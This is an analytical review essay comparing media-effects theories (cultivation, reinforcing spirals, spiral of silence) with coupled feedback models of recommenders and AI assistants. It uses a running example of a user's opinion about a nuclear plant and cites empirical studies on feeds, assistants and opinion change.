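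An assistant might instead hold people to values they would otherwise outgrow. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users whose assistants keep a record of their values and act on it. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the rules are

M(t+1) = (1−λ)·M(t) + λ·V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α·(M(t) − V(t)) + w·(E(t) − V(t))

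Here V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would best suit present conditions. The record updates at speed λ, the assistant pulls the user towards it with strength α, and the user learns from experience at speed w. If conditions change by a constant amount v at each step, these rules imply that the user stays behind by

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

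With invented values of v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and a record that updates at a speed of 0.05 raises the lag to 0.5. If the record updates ten times as fast, the lag is 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants should adapt as people change.

The assistant in this model works like the anchor in Ana's opinion, except that it slowly follows the user. People in the model rely on an assistant more when its record matches their present values. The two can therefore stay in close agreement while both fall behind E, which can make the problem hard for the user to notice. Calling this a problem assumes that E is where people ought to be. If society were becoming crueller, a slow assistant would delay the change, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting a social trend can be a moral duty.

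### Lessons from social media, and assistants that help

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies two media-effects theories to AI assistants. It draws on Slater's reinforcing spirals to suggest that a user's next question may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. It also uses Valkenburg and Peter's work on susceptibility to suggest that the same assistant may help one person reflect and lead another to seek constant reassurance.

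Li and colleagues argue that harm can build up through repeated use even if every reply is acceptable. Suppose someone keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and plausible, but after fifty of them the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. A safety test that scores replies one at a time would miss this, a problem Li and colleagues call "trajectory neglect".

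Li and colleagues also propose that assistants create a tighter feedback loop than social media does, because assistants write new content, understand what users tell them, may remember it, and connect parts of life that people once kept apart, such as work, shopping and relationships. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet compared the strength of the two loops directly. Their case for testing whole histories of use is stronger, because it requires only that some effects take more than one reply to appear.

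Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial by Cathy Fang and others that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people's difficulties may have led them to use the chatbot more.

Assistants can also change people for the better. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI that argued against users' conspiracy beliefs reduced those beliefs by 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. An assistant that argued in the same way whenever a user's confidence exceeded the evidence would make the conversation loop self-correcting. That lasting effect also makes it more plausible that sycophantic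 conversations could do lasting harm.

Companion chatbots can also reduce loneliness. Li and colleagues cite work by Julian De Freitas and others that found that, over a week, people felt less lonely just after using one. But a week is too short to show whether people who feel better after each conversation go on to see their friends more or less often.

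## What coupled models add to media-effects theory, and what they leave out

In both media-effects theories and coupled feedback models, exposure can change what people think. The main difference is that media-effects theories treat exposure as coming from outside, while in coupled models it depends partly on what people did before.

### The two traditions side by side

Some media theories already had loops of their own, so they have a separate column here.

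| | One-way media-effects theories | Media theories with feedback | Coupled models of recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a cause | The amount or content of exposure | Exposure and attitudes, each affecting the other | The rules for user and system, the starting point and chance |
| Where exposure comes from | The sender | The audience's choices from what senders offer | The loop itself |
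| Who adapts, and how fast | The audience, over days or decades | The audience, and editors over months | The user, and the system within seconds |
| Is there a common message? | Usually | Within each outlet | Not necessarily |
| Does the sender optimise a measured response? | The theory leaves this out | Sometimes, through circulation or ratings | Yes, by a stated rule |
| What counts as an effect | A difference between more and less exposed people | A change within a person, or a view held steady | The path of the user state and where it settles |

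The first row raises the question of whether posts about reactor accidents made Ana afraid of the nuclear plant or her fear filled her feed with them. A causal diagram can show influence in both directions if it has separate entries for Monday's feed, Tuesday's fear and Wednesday's feed, which turn the loop into a chain. The update rules of a coupled model have this form. Damian Trilling therefore goes too far when he argues in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* that researchers can't use the usual framework of causal inference here because its diagrams can't contain loops. It is harder to measure feeds and fears often enough to fill in the chain.

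Singer (2016), in *Transmission Creep*, objects more broadly that the older theories work best when a researcher can identify a distinct sender, message, channel and receiver. Online, the same person may send and receive messages within a minute, a story changes as people pass it on, and each person sees a different mix of messages. Singer wants researchers to study "relationship effects", in which journalists and audiences influence each other, but expects these to be hard to conceptualise and harder to model. Coupled models offer part of what she asks for, since influence in them is mutual, but they achieve this by including only two parties and reducing each to a few numbers.

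### Which differences are new

Feedback is the least novel part of coupled models, because media theories have included it since the 1950s. Jensen and Neuman (2024), in *The Effects of Elihu Katz*, point out that Katz, who helped to develop the two-step flow, wrote his master's thesis on fan mail. But the older theories often drew feedback as a line on a diagram without giving it a rate. A coupled model has to state how the sender changes in response, which makes the idea more precise.

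Adaptation to the individual is more plausibly new, since newspapers and broadcasters could not do it. But friends and salespeople have always adapted to the person in front of them, and recommenders may personalise less than people think. Mark Boukes argues that algorithms "still funnel the public to a few dominant messages" in his contribution to *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, a forum of short essays (Boukes, Metzger and colleagues, 2026). His example is the YouTuber MrBeast, who has more than 440 million subscribers. However, millions of people can watch the same video while the rest of their feeds differ widely.

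Recommender systems get feedback much faster than newspapers do. A newspaper that tracks its quarterly circulation gets sixteen readings in four years, while Narayanan estimates that a regular TikTok user leaves a record on half a million videos in that time. In the European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* (2025), Trilling singles out TikTok for how closely the algorithm's next action is tied to what the user does.

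Yet a system that learns faster doesn't make people change their minds faster. In the model of Ana's feed, her long-run opinion depends on the weights of the articles and the anchor, not on how many minutes each step takes. Speed matters more when a state of mind is brief. A recommender can respond to an evening's anger, which would have passed long before a newspaper's next circulation figures came out. A fast loop can also be more self-correcting than a slow one, because a recommender can detect boredom sooner, whereas an editor working from old figures might keep cutting foreign news months after readers had begun to miss it.

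Commercial media have long tried to maximise their audiences, so automatic optimisation also has precedents. But managers can weigh other aims against audience size, as those at Fox News seem to have done. A ranking formula applies the same objective to every selection without anyone judging the individual case, and training can produce strategies that no designer proposed. The difference from older media depends on the formula. As Trilling notes, some news organisations build editorial values into their recommenders, and many systems add randomness.

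The most plausibly new feature of recommender systems is that they combine individual adaptation with automatic optimisation. A salesperson adapts to each customer, and a television network pursues ratings from millions of viewers, but a large recommender does both at once. It also records the response to each recommendation and can use that record to choose the next one.

### Four kinds of loop

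Trilling sorts feedback loops by who takes part in them. A loop within a person links media choices with opinions, as in Slater's reinforcing spirals. A loop between people might form when politicians react to news coverage and journalists then report the reaction. Coupled models usually describe a loop between a person and an algorithm. Algorithms can also form a loop without people, as when two chatbots talk to each other or developers train an AI system on text that AI has written.

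This typology shows how much a model of one user and one recommender leaves out, because real cases often involve other actors. In one of Trilling's examples, a bot posts a message whenever a government agency edits Wikipedia. Journalists report the edits, and the government responds by making fewer of them. The bot then has less to post, and the story loses its news value. This loop corrects itself only because software, journalists and officials all respond.

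Social media connections are even harder to classify. Suppose a platform recommends a local activist's account to Ana because of posts she has liked. She follows the account, and over the next few months she and the activist influence each other. An algorithm started this loop between two people, but the typology can't be used to determine how much of the later change the algorithm caused. Trilling accepts that separating the algorithm's influence from the people's influence on each other may sometimes be impossible.

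### A further step in communication

Jensen later added a third step, the many-to-many communication of social media, to Katz and Lazarsfeld's two-step flow. In *Speaking into the system* (2017), Jensen and Rasmus Helles argued that social media also depend on many-to-one communication, in which users leave trails of data that shape later communication. Jensen and Neuman call this the fourth step. It has older counterparts, such as tax registers and military drafting, but digital media record their own use as it happens.

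In a coupled model, the fourth step corresponds to the rule by which the system updates its state, s(t), after each response. Communication scholars also include signals that people give off unintentionally, such as a pause over a headline, and ask whether people know about or agree to the recording. They also consider how platforms use what they learn to serve paying clients. Ana's interest in reactor accidents could therefore affect which political advertisements she receives as well as which posts.

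A model that uses s(t) only to choose Ana's next article leaves out these other routes back to her. But Jensen and Neuman give no rate for any of the routes, so their account can't predict whether the result will be reinforcing or self-correcting. It mainly helps modellers decide what a model should contain before they write the equations.

### Cultivation without a single screen

Cultivation theory depends more than most media-effects theories on a common message, because hours of viewing measure exposure well only if everyone sees much the same thing. Ana might spend an hour on TikTok watching videos about reactors while her neighbour spends an hour watching football, so hours of use are a much poorer measure of what either of them saw.

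News outlets can also differ widely in how they cover a single subject. Cöster and Shehata (2024), in *From Cultivation to Self-Cultivation*, examined 904 Swedish news articles about violent crime. Alarmist words such as "catastrophe" or "out of control" appeared in 32 per cent of articles from left- and right-wing alternative outlets, compared with 5 per cent of those from traditional outlets. Cöster and Shehata propose the term "self-cultivation" for what happens when people choose sources that match their view of the world and those sources then strengthen it.

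Miriam Metzger, who also contributed to the forum that Boukes edited, thinks even this overstates how much control people have. She describes a shift from selective exposure to "selected exposure", in which an algorithm delivers content that people did not seek. Her main example is a 2024 study by Baker and others, who set up TikTok and YouTube accounts in the name of teenage boys. All of the accounts received toxic content within 23 minutes, whether they had searched for sport or for misogynistic influencers. The study supports Metzger's point about control, but it fits poorly with her claim that audiences are fragmenting, because accounts with different interests received similar material, which is closer to what cultivation theory predicts.

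Defenders of cultivation theory reply that its predictions have survived earlier changes in media. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021), a meta-analysis of 3,842 estimates from five decades, found that the average correlation stayed much the same while television changed. Prince (2018) argues that television still dominates the culture because digital access has led people to watch more of it. The theory may also extend to newer media. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 460 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.123 between social media use and a range of attitudes and beliefs, slightly higher than the 0.107 for television.

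If personalised feeds simply pulled people in opposite directions, the correlations for overall use should largely cancel out. But comparing the two meta-analyses supports the critics more. For television, total viewing was more strongly associated with people's beliefs than viewing of particular genres was, which fits the idea of a single message system. For social media, exposure to specific types of content was more strongly associated with beliefs than general use was, as one would expect if users received several different messages. The defence is therefore stronger for television than for social media, although neither set of correlations shows whether media use shapes beliefs or beliefs shape media use.

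Cultivation could still work through something that different feeds have in common. Ana's feed and her neighbour's might share no subjects but both be full of conflict, and both users might come to think that people are more hostile than they are. Gerbner began by analysing what television showed. The equivalent now would be to collect what many users saw and look for patterns across their feeds.

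### What the equations leave out

In the model of Ana's feed, an article against the plant has the value +1 for everyone. Media researchers have long known that people can take different meanings from the same material. In the 1980s, Tamar Liebes and Katz asked audiences in several countries to retell episodes of the American television series *Dallas*. Viewers interpreted the story in terms of their own cultures, and Japanese viewers rejected it. Ana may read a report that a reactor shut down automatically as a narrow escape, while an engineer reads it as proof that the safety system worked.

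A model that leaves out how users interpret content can make a recommender look more powerful than it is. Suppose Ana perceives every article as shifted towards her own side by half the value of her opinion. If her opinion is 0.30, a balanced feed seems to her to have an average position of 0.15. In the linear version of the model, this habit produces a loop gain of 0.25 even if the recommender has no effect.

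| Ana's feed | Long-run opinion if she takes articles at face value | Long-run opinion if she reads them in her own favour |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Responsive (loop gain 0.45) | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The last figure is high because the two loop gains add up to 0.70. A researcher who ignored interpretation would attribute the whole rise from 0.15 to 0.50 to the feed. But either giving Ana a balanced feed or persuading her to read more even-handedly would alone remove most of the rise.

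Social identity is also missing from most of these models. Slater expected spirals to be strongest in groups with "a culture of suspicion of outside influences", as Cöster and Shehata quote him. To a member of such a group, a newspaper's denial may count as evidence that the group was right. Outside sources, which many models rely on to moderate people's views, would then make that person's views more extreme.

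Identities may also change more slowly than opinions. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues but not party loyalty. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. A model that describes the user's state with a single number can't represent both. Representing both would require a fast variable for opinions and a slow one for identity, and identity might determine where opinions eventually settle.

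Institutions can determine whether a feedback loop corrects errors or spreads them. Trilling cites a 2018 study of American media in which Yochai Benkler and colleagues found that self-correcting feedback among left-wing and non-partisan outlets limited the spread of demonstrably false partisan statements. Among right-wing outlets, they found reinforcing feedback that made the network susceptible to rumours and conspiracy theories. People in both groups use many of the same platforms, so a model containing only users and a recommender would probably miss the difference. Some general models include creators, but they rarely include editors, owners or professional rules about checking a story.

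Coupled models can represent differences between people by giving each person different weights. Modellers usually choose these weights, whereas researchers such as Valkenburg have estimated how responses vary among adolescents. The models also need measured attitudes. Platform logs and browsing histories donated by volunteers can cover years of behaviour, but they contain no regular record of what people thought. Panel surveys ask what people think, but usually only a few times. Trilling recommends studying fewer people at many more points in time. Linking frequent short surveys to records of what the same people saw would provide both the attitude and exposure data that a coupled model needs. The European Union's Digital Services Act may eventually help by giving researchers access to data on exposure as well as on likes and shares.

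### What media theory leaves unspecified

Media theories, by contrast, usually describe people in more detail but seldom state a rule for the system. Metzger, for example, proposes that agenda-setting theory should recognise that algorithms now decide which issues gain prominence. This is reasonable, but it doesn't predict which issues those will be. X's ranking formula allows a prediction, since a higher weight on replies should favour issues that people argue about.

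Most media theories also don't specify where a process will end. "Reinforcement" could mean that Ana's opposition to the plant rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and stops, or that it keeps rising. Slater does describe escalation as likely in groups "closed to outside influences", but groups can be more or less closed, and his theory doesn't specify how closed a group has to be.

Cöster and Shehata surveyed Swedes three times between March 2018 and October 2019 about whether violent crime was getting worse, and 1,508 people answered all three surveys. They found that these beliefs and the use of traditional news had no significant effect on each other. But people who sought out alternative news later had slightly more negative beliefs about crime (a standardised effect of 0.04), and people with more negative beliefs later sought out more alternative news (0.08). Cöster and Shehata infer from these mutual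 effects that beliefs about crime become increasingly polarised.

As with the Swedish teenagers, however, positive cross-effects produce runaway growth only if they outweigh the fading of deviations between surveys. The product of the two cross-effects here is 0.0032, so if both variables persisted equally, more than about 94 per cent of any deviation in each would have to remain at the next survey for growth to run away. Otherwise the spiral would make differences between people last longer but not grow indefinitely.

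The researchers' model also did not separate people's stable baselines from changes within each person. Their measure of alternative news use included looking for news that reports issues "the way I see them", so it partly measured selection, as they acknowledge. The condition for escalation doesn't solve these problems, because it is only as accurate as the estimates used in it.

### Do heavy users become more alike?

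Cultivation theory predicts that heavy users from different backgrounds will move towards a common view, but Cöster and Shehata expect reinforcing spirals to push people who choose different sources further apart. Coupled models can produce either result. Rossi and colleagues' recommender can drive two readers to opposite sides, while Dean and Morgenstern's can lead several users to the same favourite item.

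Cöster and Shehata's own surveys show no overall divergence in beliefs about crime. The standard deviation was 1.51 in the first survey, 1.10 in the second and 1.11 in the third. A small group could still have moved away from everyone else without widening the overall spread.

Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cultivation*, looked for convergence in how people write on three opt-in feeds on the social network Bluesky, namely News, Science, and Blacksky, which centres on Black users. They compared tens of thousands of people who engaged with each feed with people who had written and behaved similarly beforehand but never engaged with it. Afterwards, users' posts were closer in meaning to their feed's content than the comparison group's posts were, by 0.51 standard deviations for Science, 0.40 for News and 0.19 for Blacksky. Pal and colleagues conclude that feeds produce several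 mainstreams rather than one.

Their results also contain some signs of a single mainstream. Users of all three feeds used much less internet slang and fewer words such as "I" and "me" than the comparison groups. The evidence that the feeds caused these changes is limited, because the researchers counted exposure from the first time a person liked, shared or otherwise engaged with a feed. Someone who takes up astronomy may start using the Science feed and writing about science at the same time, even if the feed has no influence.

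Researchers could run a stronger test by randomly encouraging some users to spend more time on their feeds, then measuring how much opinions differ within and between groups that began with different views. Cultivation predicts that both differences will shrink, while self-cultivation predicts that differences within groups will shrink and differences between groups will grow.

### Does a minority fall silent?

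In the spiral of silence, people who think they are outnumbered tend to stop speaking. Boukes suggests that personalised feeds may create "spirals of amplification" instead. If a supporter of the nuclear plant sees mostly posts by other supporters, they may feel part of a majority and speak up, even if most of the town is opposed. Opponents could become louder at the same time if their feeds mostly show posts by other opponents.

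Singer describes a 2003 experiment by McDevitt and others in which people with the minority view on abortion tended to speak up more online than those with the majority view. But the experiment predates today's personalised feeds, and people may speak more freely online for other reasons, such as anonymity. To test Boukes's idea, researchers could randomly vary the share of like-minded posts in people's feeds without telling them what the wider public thinks. If his explanation is right, a larger share should raise people's estimates of how many others agree with them, which should then make them more willing to speak.

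### What happens after a reset?

Suppose Ana's opinion has settled at 0.60 while her feed mostly opposes the plant, and the platform then erases everything it has recorded about her. A one-way theory would treat her next feed as a new source of exposure. If that feed stayed balanced, the anchored model implies her opinion would fall to 0.15.

But a responsive recommender would start learning from someone its earlier choices had already influenced. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the restarted system would show her one article from each side. She would have about a 59 per cent chance of clicking only on the article against the plant, and a 5 per cent chance of clicking only on the one in favour. When she first joined, these chances were 41 and 13 per cent. The old feed would therefore probably return, and her opinion would stay high. On a platform like X, the accounts she still followed would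 make this more likely.

Slater's theory also allows for recovery after a reset, because Ana could look for like-minded articles herself. An experiment could separate these explanations by erasing the records of two random groups of users, then returning one group to the normal recommender and giving the other a feed that stayed balanced whatever they clicked on. If opinions moved back towards their original level only on the balanced feed, the recommender's response to users had been sustaining those opinions. If opinions did not move in either group, the researchers would have to look for the cause in the users' own choices, their friends or a lasting change in what they believed.
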